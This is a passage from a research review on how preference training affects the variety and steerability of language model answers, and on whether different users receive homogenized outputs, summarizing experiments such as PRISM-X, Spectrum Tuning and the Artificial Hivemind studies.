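Participants also rated six ways a system could learn about them for usefulness, comfort and how much control they kept. The researchers called two of these active, because users deliberately provide the information: written instructions and ratings of answers, which averaged 74 out of 100. The four passive methods averaged 52. Access to past chats scored about 64, demographic information 61, psychological characteristics 50, and physical reactions such as facial expressions 36. Participants found past chats nearly as useful as written instructions but felt they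 had less control.

The individual model learned from ratings, which people found to be one of the most acceptable methods. Some products instead draw on chat history, which people find useful but are less comfortable with.

### Why the studies disagree about prompting

In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, describing a user's tastes in the prompt raised the win rate to 68%. But in *PRISM-X*, people chose a model given a description of the user less often than the original model.

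The descriptions contained very different information. Fradkin and colleagues gave the model direct instructions about features that the simulated user was known to care about. The *PRISM-X* profiles described the user as a person. One described a retired man who valued teamwork, unity and a respectful tone, and the model had to work out what that implied for its next answer. Demographic facts left even more to inference. A model can act far more easily on an instruction to keep an answer short than on the fact that the user is between 55 and 64.

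All the *PRISM-X* models also had instructions to answer in about 50 words, which leaves little room for tables, links or large differences in length. Fradkin and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain from steering to links, emoji, tables and length, so the limit may have prevented the prompted model from using the features that help most. The prompted model also wrote the shortest answers, and people disliked short answers.

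Differences between the models probably matter too, though they cannot be the whole explanation. *PRISM-X* used small open models without optimizing the prompts, and its researchers expect prompting to work better with leading models. But in that study, participants rated the prompted 70B model six points lower than the prompted 8B one. In the simulation, steering helped all six models that Fradkin and colleagues tested, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with win rates of 67–71% against each model's own unsteered answers.

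The two studies also had different judges. A simulated user who likes links always gives credit for one, whereas a real person may find the link broken or irrelevant. The simulation therefore shows roughly what prompting could achieve if a developer knew someone's tastes exactly and had measured the right ones. This is compatible with the finding in *PRISM-X* that a general description of a person can fail to help, at least in very short answers from these models.

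### An experiment that could decide between them

The test needs real people, because simulated judges can get the overall result right while misjudging individuals. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's profile. Its rankings of the four models across all participants closely matched the human ones. But when it read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, its agreement with the human choice fell to 32%, and it strongly favoured whichever model it saw first.

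A decisive experiment would use one current model throughout and set no word limit. In a first stage, people would make about forty choices between varied answers to their own requests. Some weeks later, they would send new requests and receive, in random order and without labels, the results of several methods:

- one answer with no information about the user;
- one answer with instructions learned from that user's choices;
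- one answer with instructions learned from a different user's choices;
- one answer with a general portrait of the user;
- three samples with no information about the user, from which the user picks one;
- three samples with the user's own instructions, from which the user picks one.

The answer written with another person's instructions is an essential control. If it does as well as the answer written with the user's own, the benefit comes from having any instructions at all, not from knowing the user. If the answer written with the user's own instructions wins but the one written with the portrait does not, both studies' findings hold for the kind of prompt each tested. Leaving out the word limit would show whether it caused the poor result in *PRISM-X*, and comparing answers of similar length would show whether people were merely choosing the longest.

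To test whether choosing among samples is worth the trouble, the experiment would have to record how long people spent reading. It should also compare each person's pick with a new answer on another day to test whether tastes last, since part of any preference for one's own choice is temporary.

The experiment would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from chance at the 5% significance level. To tell 61% from 65%, the gap between ten samples and ten models in the simulation, it would need about 2,300 for each method. Several comparisons by one person are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher. *PRISM-X* had about 2,000 usable trials, which is enough to detect a large effect of prompting but not to rank methods that differ by a few points.

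## What preference training does to variety and steerability

Post-training can reduce both the variety of a model's answers and its responsiveness to a description of the user. Offering a choice of samples helps only if the answers differ, and describing the user helps only if the model acts on the description. The mathematics of reward training directly implies that answers will narrow, but it doesn't imply a loss of steerability, so researchers have had to look for that loss in experiments.

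### How a narrow majority becomes a fixed answer

In RLHF, the developer maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

Σ π(y|x) × R(x, y) − (1/β) × Σ π(y|x) × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The second sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The number β sets the training pressure, because a larger β weakens the penalty.

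Suppose answer A scores higher than answer B by Δ. Moving a little probability from B to A raises the expected reward in proportion to Δ. It also raises the penalty, by more and more as the odds shift. Training ideally stops where the two effects balance, which is where

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp(βΔ)

Reward training therefore multiplies the original odds between two answers by exp(βΔ). If 55% of raters prefer A, the usual choice model sets Δ at log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The table shows how often a model that started with even odds would answer A after training.

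| Raters who prefer A | Δ | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. Higher values of β exaggerate the majority, and at β = 20 a ten-point lead almost eliminates the minority answer. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the original model gave A one time in ten, the 55% majority would raise A to 45% at β = 10 and 86% at β = 20.

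*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes removing the pull towards the top-scoring answer, which the penalty only opposes. The method divides each answer's reward by the probability the model currently gives it, so the probabilities become proportional to the rewards. In the earlier café example, the name that scored 0.90 would get 4.9% of requests and each of the twenty that scored 0.88 would get 4.8%. But an answer with half the reward of the best one would appear half as often, which is a poor rule for medical questions.

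The formula for the odds applies to each input separately, so it does not predict how training affects steerability. A request with the instruction "put the group first" is a different input from the same request without it. A developer who rewarded the right answer to each could make the answers to both less varied and keep the model steerable. Steerability suffers only if training on the request without the instruction also changes how the model answers the request with it.

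A simple calculation shows why it might. Suppose a clue about the user multiplies the odds of B against A by ten. If the model's default is 55% A, the clue raises B to 89%. If the default is 88% A, B rises to 58%. If it is 98% A, B rises to only 17%, so the model still mostly chooses A despite the clue. A clear instruction might still succeed, because it could multiply the odds by far more than ten.

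### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested for this effect by deliberately training models towards one side of various disagreements. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. For example, should a traveller fix the whole schedule in advance or decide along the way? Each pair of answers represents opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, which come from the work of Geert Hofstede:

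- accepting or questioning unequal authority;
- individual choice or loyalty to the group;
- predictability or flexibility;
- competition and status or care and quality of life;
- future benefits or past and present commitments;
- enjoyment or restraint.

The researchers trained twelve copies of a model, one towards each end of each dimension. They used the answer at the chosen end as the target for every training question, and no question asked the model to take the other side. Real post-training combines many aims, including following instructions, so these experiments isolate one kind of pressure and don't describe any finished product.

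The experiments used three training methods. GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 were trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the target answer. Llama was also trained with RLHF, and GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same objective as RLHF but trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

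At each stage of training, the researchers gave the models new questions in three forms. The first asked what the model would do. The second told it to follow a stated principle, such as putting personal choice first. The third asked only which of the two answers matched the principle. On the second and third forms, a model passed a question only if it got both ends right. The researchers then gave the fully trained Llama copies further training on the third form, with correct answers for both ends. The table shows the averages for Llama's twelve copies after supervised fine-tuning.

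| Share of new questions | Original model | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The original model scores 50% on the first measure automatically, because each dimension has one copy trained towards each end. After one-sided training, the models chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. Steerability had fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. The models learned a general leaning that extended to subjects they had never trained on. The researchers had held back every question about work and family, and steerability on those questions also fell to about 1%.

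The other methods had similar effects, but their results also showed that a model can have a narrow default and remain steerable. DPO produced an almost completely one-sided default at every pressure tested, but steerability ranged from below 25% at β = 20 to above 80% at β = 0.5. A developer could therefore choose a pressure that makes the default firm while most instructions still work.

### What disagreement among raters changed

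For RLHF, Dierking and colleagues also varied how strongly the raters agreed. At the highest pressure, β = 1,000, the models chose the trained side on 92% of questions when the raters were unanimous and 93% when they were split 75/25, so a dissenting quarter of the raters made almost no difference to the default. When the raters were split 55/45, the figure fell to 70%.

The 55/45 result may look milder than the formula predicts. The reward models had learned typical gaps of 0.01 or less, not 0.20, partly because of how the researchers simulated disagreement. They gave each question one label, with 55% of the labels favouring one side, so the reward models were never trained on a divided vote about a single question. In the researchers' figures, these reward models scored the majority's side higher on about two thirds of new questions. At β = 1,000, even a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds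 by about 22,000. The trained model could therefore give nearly the same answer every time it was asked a given question, and still take the majority's side on only 70% of questions.

The default measure is limited because it records which answer is more probable, but not by how much. A model that gave the trained side a 51% probability on every question would score the same as one that never chose the other side. The RLHF figures are also less certain because the models often put less than half of their probability on the two answer letters that the test compared.

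### Unable or unwilling

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't recognize which answer the instruction calls for, or because it recognizes that answer but gives its own preferred one anyway. The recognition test separates these cases. Dierking and colleagues found that most failures came from not recognizing the matching answers, and that instructions rarely worked when a model couldn't recognize them. On a smaller set of questions, the model recognized the matching answers but still didn't comply.

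A small amount of recognition training brought steerability back from near zero to 95%, slightly above its original level, while the default largely stayed where the one-sided training had put it. This is close to what the second design needs, which is a stable default that changes when the context calls for something else.

The average doesn't show how much the copies varied. In ten of the twelve, the default stayed on the trained side for at least 92% of questions, but the figure was only 74% in one and 35% in another. The result doesn't prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so practice on one may have helped with the other directly. Recognition training also did some damage. When the models later answered in their own words, the judge accepted only 87% of the answers as valid, and only 21% from the worst copy.

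### Choosing an option and writing an answer

People rarely ask a model to pick between A and B, so Dierking and colleagues also removed the options and had the models give a view in a few sentences. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully supports the requested side. Before training, Llama's answers averaged 6.28 when it was told to take a side. After training, its answers averaged 5.12 when it was told to oppose the trained side.

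The models almost never picked the right option in the multiple-choice test, but they still leaned the right way on average. The 0.9% figure therefore greatly overstates the effect a user would notice in conversation. The default carried over more strongly, with the average without instructions moving from 4.00 to 6.09, towards the trained side, even though the models had trained only on multiple-choice questions.

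The effect of pressure was less clear in free text. RLHF models became less steerable as training went on, but models with lower β were less steerable than those with higher β, averaging 4.31 at β = 10 and 5.38 at β = 1,000. Each setting had only one training run per copy, so chance may have played a part, but higher pressure does not reliably mean worse steering across tests.

The link between recognition and steering is weaker in a second dataset. The researchers took 719 political questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers, and trained Llama towards one group or the other. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65%, and the model's default answer stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. A model can therefore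 be hard to steer even before one-sided training, and recognition training can help.

### Setting the mix of views directly

Recognition training still leaves the model's default answers with a narrow range of views. For requests where a developer wants several views to appear without the user asking for them, Dierking and colleagues propose *stance-distribution matching*. The developer chooses a target mix, such as 55% for one view and 45% for the other. Training then maximizes the usual RLHF objective minus a second penalty, which grows as the mix of views in the model's answers moves away from the target.

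The first of two theorems about the ideal solution is that the new penalty changes only how often each perspective appears. Among answers that express the same perspective, the relative probabilities are the same as under ordinary RLHF, so training can still favour the clearest and best-written case for each view.

The second theorem shows that the resulting mix is a compromise between the mix RLHF would produce and the target. The strengths of the two penalties determine how close it comes to each. In the 55/45 example, RLHF at β = 20 gives the majority view 98% of the answers. With a 55/45 target and the new penalty at a strength of 1, the majority view gets 59%. The majority's share stays below 60% however far the developer raises β, so more pressure to earn reward no longer drives out the minority view.

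The practical version is looser than the theory. One language model decides whether a request involves the chosen dimension, and another rates the position each sampled answer takes. The system keeps a running count of recent ratings and gives extra reward to answers whose position has been too rare. This count covers all relevant requests together, so a model could meet the target by always giving an individualist answer to one question and a collectivist answer to another. Someone who repeated a question would then get the same view each time.

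The researchers argue that this is the more natural goal, since what matters in use is that views appear in the right proportions overall. This goal does less to increase output diversity as defined here, or to help a user who wants to see an alternative.

They tried the method in two runs. In the first, they rewarded competition and status while setting a target for views on authority. The probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and the distance between the views on authority and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the distance fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both the rewarded dimension and the one with the target. They did not test whether the method keeps a model steerable.

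### Where in post-training variety falls

One-sided experiments cannot show which part of ordinary post-training reduces output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. The study sampled 16 answers to each request in 15 tasks and measured how much they differed in meaning.

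The "Think" version reasons before it answers, while "Instruct" answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning, but on different data. "RL-Zero" went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
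| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity. Think lost most of its variety while learning to imitate examples, before any training on preferences or rewards, so there was little left for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss to the narrow source of its 2.3 million examples, which came from only two other models.

Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued on examples from a wider set of sources. This recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, so some of the loss was reversible. DPO then removed much of the recovered diversity. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct also started from a model that had already narrowed. But the same method reduced diversity by 4 points in one version and 23 in the other, so the loss is hard to attribute to any one method.

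Part of the loss of variety is welcome, since a base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss across all answers with the loss among correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained among correct answers. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics and 83% for following precise instructions. Some of the remaining loss on open questions may come from models combining several views into one fuller answer.

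Think's diversity fell most on requests that involve values or contested claims, with a 78% drop on requests from PRISM. The measure can't show which views disappeared, or whether any did. In story writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from about 7 to under 3, even though the vocabulary became more varied. A language model judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

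RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety but was much less reliable. It solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, while Think solved 93%.

### Getting variety back without retraining

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out its reasoning before answering makes Think's answers more alike. When they switched the reasoning off, diversity hardly changed, though accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on most of the checkable tasks. They conclude that training builds in the loss of diversity, so developers cannot fix it when the model is in use.

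That holds for a developer who has only the trained model, but Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also uses the base model. Alignment training concentrates the probabilities especially sharply at the start of an answer, so the first few words may already commit the model to one direction. Yang's system, BACO, chooses which of the two models generates each token. This gave a better combination of variety and quality than changing settings such as temperature could give with either model alone. However, the developer has to run both models, and few companies offer their base models to customers.

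### Steering by example

Dierking and colleagues steered their models with explicit principles. People often supply something less direct, such as a few of their old emails and a request for another in the same style. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, studied this kind of steering in released models, which had gone through ordinary post-training. They set three goals for a model that has to serve varied people:

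- in-context steerability, which means using new information to override what the model would otherwise expect;
- coverage of the valid answers, when there are many;
- distributional alignment, which extends distributional pluralism from populations to random processes.

Researchers assembled Spectrum Suite, a set of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, to measure variety and steerability. Many tasks give the model several answers by one person, such as survey replies, and require it to predict the next. The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Nearly all the others showed no significant difference. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning trains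 for.

The tuned models kept their general ability to learn from examples. On eight standard tests of knowledge and skill, with examples in the prompt, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Tuning lowered performance mainly where the examples had to change the model's expectations. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models expectations too strong for a few examples to override, as in the calculation with the clue above, but they did not test this explanation.

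### How Spectrum Tuning works

One remedy is another round of training that starts from the base model. The algorithm takes one task at a time, such as one person's answers to a survey, and writes out a description of the task followed by the question-answer pairs in random order. The model learns to predict only the answers, each from all the text before it. In a fifth of cases, the algorithm leaves out the description, so the model has to work from the examples alone. Training goes through the data once.

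For the first answer, the model has only the description, which many answers could follow, so it does best by matching how often each one occurs. If people split 60/40 between A and B, a model that predicts A with probability 0.6 has an average error of 0.97 bits on the standard logarithmic measure. A model that predicts A with probability 0.98 has an average error of 2.27 bits, because its error is large whenever someone answers B. The second model would still score higher under a reward for the most popular answer. For later answers, the model can reduce its error further by using the earlier ones to infer what this person is like.

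The same step therefore trains the model to vary its answers by default and to adapt them to context. It is still supervised fine-tuning, the method that narrowed Olmo's outputs and made the cultural models one-sided, but here the training examples contain the variety the model is supposed to learn.

### What the retrained models gained

Spectrum Tuning's clearest gain was in coverage, the number of different valid answers a model produces. Each model gave 100 answers to each of 22 requests with many valid answers, working from only a description. Instruction-tuned models mostly gave valid answers but repeated them, while base models often gave invalid ones. Spectrum Tuning produced an average of 40 different valid answers with Gemma, 32 with Qwen and 37 with Llama. The better of each model's existing versions, base or instruction-tuned, averaged 6, 10 and 24.

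The retrained models also matched populations well. Across 21 comparisons on new datasets, they came closer to the target proportions than the base models in 10, did equally well in 10 and worse in one. The instruction-tuned models were further from the target than the base models in 20 of the 21.

Steerability improved less. Spectrum Tuning largely preserved the base models' steerability, which ordinary tuning often damages, but added little to it. In 15 multiple-choice comparisons, the retrained models were as accurate as the base models in 10, better in 3 and worse in 2. They assigned better probabilities in 14 of the 15, which helps a system judge when to ask the user a question. On free text, the retrained and base models mostly tied.

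The retrained models are also weaker assistants, performing about as well as base models on general tests and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. When people judged replies to open-ended chat requests, the retrained Gemma gave more distinct, usable answers than either the base or instruction-tuned version on one set of prompts. On another set, it did no better than the base model, and it often ignored limits such as "in five words".

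### What carries over from training on distributions

A developer who wants a model's answers to match a population's can't survey that population on every question. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested how far training a model to match a population's answers carries over beyond the training questions, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One dataset had 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans, with the share of people who chose each option.

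Jo measured how far the model's probabilities would have to shift along the scale of options to match the public's. The average distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on questions the model had not seen. Choosing the best single temperature reduced it only to 0.17; temperature can't correct the order in which a model ranks the options.

Jo trained separate models on eight topics, including religion, politics and COVID-19, and tested each on the other topics. Nearly every combination improved, with the largest gains between related subjects. Training on politics, for instance, made answers about trust in institutions more representative. One-sided training similarly spread to new domains in the cultural experiments, so a general leaning can carry over whether it is towards one side or towards the public's actual division of opinion.

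The training had side effects that would have been hard to predict from the data. Training on the survey questions lowered scores on a general knowledge test in almost all of the subjects Jo reports. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people name, for example, something that people read, raised them. But the *Family Feud* model broke off about a third of its short stories early. It also told more varied jokes than before but consistently left out the punchline. A measure of diversity alone might have counted these jokes as an improvement. Jo studied only one very small model and judged its free-form writing informally on eight questions, so larger models may not show the same faults.

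### Whether variety and steerability compete

Narrow training tends to reduce both variety and steerability, while Spectrum Tuning improved coverage without a general loss of steerability. Nothing in these studies suggests that a model has to give up one to gain the other. The two designs sometimes need different training because a developer may want a firm default, but steering does not require one.

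Variety and steerability are separable, though, and steerability looks easier to restore. DPO at low pressure reduced the variety of default outputs but left most of the steerability intact, and recognition training restored steerability without changing the default outputs much. The input-sensitivity design is therefore feasible in principle even after heavy preference training. It is uncertain whether recognition training also works for the indirect signs of preference that users give in practice, because the experiments used explicit principles and an emphatic instruction to follow them without exception.

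*AntiPaSTO* (2026), another study of Olmo 3, provides further but weak evidence that diversity and steerability are separate. It steers models by changing their internal representations instead of their prompts. DPO reduced steerability in both Think and Instruct. Reinforcement learning then raised Think's steerability score from 1.2 to 6.4, while Instruct's fell from 0.6 to 0.3. The two finished models had kept almost the same share of their diversity, so diversity alone doesn't explain the gap. But the scores were very low throughout, and the base model scored zero, perhaps because it cannot follow instructions.

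The stronger conflict is between both properties and the training that makes a single answer as good as possible. Base models and RL-Zero keep their variety but make more mistakes. Spectrum-tuned models cover more of the possible answers but are worse at chat. Stance-distribution matching is meant to limit the conflict by applying its target only to requests where several views are reasonable. Halpern and colleagues' approach is to train several versions, so that each can be narrow while the set stays varied. Sorensen and colleagues hope to combine the strengths of both kinds of training but acknowledge that the conflict may be too basic to remove. In that case, developers would need one model for the best single answer and another for the full range, and would have to choose between them for each request.

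## Whether models give different users the same answers

If training has narrowed a model's answers, people who send the same request may get much the same reply. One form of *homogenization* is growing similarity among the answers that different users receive. The best-known evidence for it comes from Jiang and colleagues, whose main experiment sent each model the same request repeatedly with no context. Real users word their requests differently and have different histories, so similar answers in this test don't necessarily mean that different users get similar answers.

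### Fifty answers to each request

Jiang and colleagues took their requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o classed 26,070 of 37,426 short English requests as open-ended, meaning they allow many good answers. The experiment used 100 of these. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1, with a common setting that excludes the least likely tokens.

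To compare answers, the researchers converted each one into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get lists that point in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two lists a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as arrows in space. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. Fifty answers form 1,225 pairs, and the researchers averaged the similarity over all of them.

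For the 25 models reported in detail, the average was above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto. For each request, the researchers pooled the 1,250 answers from the 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike, which came from about eight models on average.

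Another way of sampling, min-p, made little difference. It excludes tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one, which allows higher temperatures, but at a temperature of 2, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to preserve variety during training rather than rely on users to choose the right settings.

### How much likeness the request itself causes

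Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a tone, even if they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing such answers with answers to unrelated requests cannot show whether they are similar for these reasons or because they repeat the same ideas. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the 0.1–0.2 range as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

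For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used the original answers from 43 of the models and looked only at pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas. In one such pair, one answer compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief. The researchers identified these pairs in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer.

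| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from one model, with min-p sampling | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to the embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, according to Claude Fable 5 | 54% | 20% |

Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas also pass the 0.8 threshold. Pairs from one model pass it 1.9 to 3.1 times as often, so models do repeat themselves beyond what the request causes, though much less than the original comparison suggested. The answers in the stricter comparison all came from models, so if models share a style, some of the similarity attributed to the request may be due to that style.

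The finding that the 50 most similar answers came from eight models has the same problem. Those 50 would come from about 22 models if the models' answers were completely mixed together, and from only one if every model had its own distinct answers. Eight is between the two, but nobody has measured the equivalent number for 25 independent writers.

### One river and many rare metaphors

The original paper's most striking example was a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had Claude Fable 5 list what each of the 750 answers compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, followed by a sculptor (18%), a pickpocket (16%) and a weaver (14%).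 In the original models' answers, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers therefore have one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones, rather than two main groups.

Homogenization is still a concern after this correction. If two people each put the question to a randomly chosen model from the 15, the probability that both get a river is 0.805², or about 65%. With the older models, it is 81%. However, responses about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so other requests probably produce less repetition.

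The new experiment supports the original study's basic measurement. Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805, so the effect persists in newer models. The description of two clusters does not hold, and the 0.8 threshold is weaker evidence of shared ideas than it first seemed. The data also don't show that models are less varied than people. The river is a very old metaphor, and many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

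### Whether a different prompt is enough

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that the remedy has to come from training. Jiang and colleagues had tested one alternative sampling method, and its failure is little evidence about whether different prompts would work. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, or by asking it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. All five wordings usually increased the spread of the embeddings. The poet instruction made the answers vary in more directions, raising a measure of this from 13.8 to 44.8.

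The number of ideas changed much less. The answers on a topic contained the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas with the plain request and 4.0 with the poet instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% of the answers that could be classified to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the share of answers that could not be classified roughly doubled, so some of the added variety may be due to vaguer answers.

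*Beyond the Hivemind* (2026) found that, in models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, neither changing the sampling method nor telling the model to invent an unusual persona was enough by itself to diversify answers, but the two worked together. Negatively correlated sampling changed the kinds of answer in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where the model's context included its previous answers, so it could avoid repeating them. When users send separate requests, the model doesn't have the answers it gave to others, so it may repeat them.

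### How well the measures work

Embeddings respond to style as well as ideas, so a change in similarity is hard to interpret. Researchers can test a measure on sets of answers that already have human-based diversity labels. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports that on one such benchmark, the best earlier measure, based on sentence embeddings, could classify the sets as high or low diversity with 89.7% accuracy, given the best possible cutoff.

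The paper's own method shows a base model several answers in a row and measures how hard the last one is to predict, without using embeddings. If the earlier answers make the last one easy to predict, the answers have something in common. The method multiplies this difficulty by a plausibility score, because random characters would otherwise count as highly diverse. Its accuracy on the same benchmark was 84.6%. Both measures therefore make mistakes even when separating high diversity from low, which is easier than judging a small change in either direction.

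### Comparing models with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) includes human answers in its comparison. It uses 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a dataset written by volunteers, in which each request has about three answers by different people. The researchers had 23 open-weight models answer each request 50 times and measured how similar the answers were, using the same embedding model as the original study.

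The table places their results next to the two baselines that Schaeffer and colleagues measured:

| Pair of answers | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to different requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two people, same request | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Models, same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two different models, same request | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
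| One model twice, same request | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

The two studies used different requests, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, models score higher than people, but people who answer the same request already score 0.66, which supports the argument that most of the increase from 0.11 comes from the request.

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because each answer then comes from a separate source. The gap in similarity is 0.09, with the models' answers more alike in 12 of the 13 languages and people's more alike in Basque. The gap between one model and different people is larger, at 0.20, and appeared in every language. This compares one source with several, but Davey and colleagues argue that it reflects how people use AI, since most people hear from many other people while a great many consult the same model.

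Differences in length do not seem to explain the result. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, so the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters and measured the overlap in four-character sequences between each pair. The overlap was 27% between answers from one model and 13% between answers from different people. The cut is crude because it leaves most human answers whole but keeps only the opening of most model answers.

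The study fills much of the gap that Schaeffer and colleagues identified by showing that people's answers to the same requests are less alike as texts than the models' are. It doesn't establish how much narrower the models' ideas are, because nobody labelled the ideas, and three volunteers may express the same thought in very different styles. Three answers per request are also too few to show how often people would choose a favourite such as the river. The models were all open-weight, so the result may not hold for the closed models that most people use.

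The gap was also larger when a model was better at the language, as measured by a translation test. This is only a correlation, and part of it may reflect how the models were trained. If it holds, speakers of less common languages may get more similar answers as models improve at those languages.

### What repeating one request leaves out

All these experiments hold the context fixed, so they measure output diversity but not input sensitivity.

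Suppose a model answers "suggest a dinner for tonight" with lentil soup 50 times out of 50. In a test like Jiang and colleagues', its answers would have a similarity of 1. The same model might suggest a salad to someone without an oven and fish to someone who is tired of soup. It could even give every user a different dish based on their context, although the test showed no variety. A model that ignored context and sampled from twenty dishes would do far better on the test.

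Rewording a request for the same task can affect a model's answers more than repeating the request does. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, had 12 models suggest uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and collected 100 responses to each wording from each model. A scoring program rated how original the ideas were.

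| Source of the variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered | 41% | 51% |
| Which prompt it received | 36% | 4% |
| Prompts that work better with some models than others | 12% | 11% |
| Repeating the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

The first row doesn't apply to someone who always uses the same model. For that person, the prompt accounts for about 82% of the remaining variation in originality and repetition for 18%, while repetition accounts for 69% of the remaining variation in the number of ideas. A test with one prompt can therefore miss most of the variation in originality but capture most of the variation in the number of ideas. These figures don't measure how much users' answers would differ, because some of the ten prompts gave explicit advice on being creative, and two equally original answers may contain the same ideas.

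Context can make a model's answers differ between users only if the users' contexts differ. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) compared 100 replies to the same message, with and without the conversation that led up to it. The similarity among each model's replies was 0.75–0.78 without the conversation and 0.72–0.80 with it. The conversation was the same for every reply to a message, so including it was unlikely to make a model's replies differ from one another.

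### Stories with different beginnings

The strongest claim that context removes homogenization comes from *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, a student project at Princeton by Ghods, Liu and colleagues. They describe a "cold-start problem", in which models write similar stories because they all start from the same short prompt. The paper is undated, but its references show it was written no earlier than May 2025. According to a note on the first page, the paper is provocative and its results reveal more about flaws in the measures than about homogenization.

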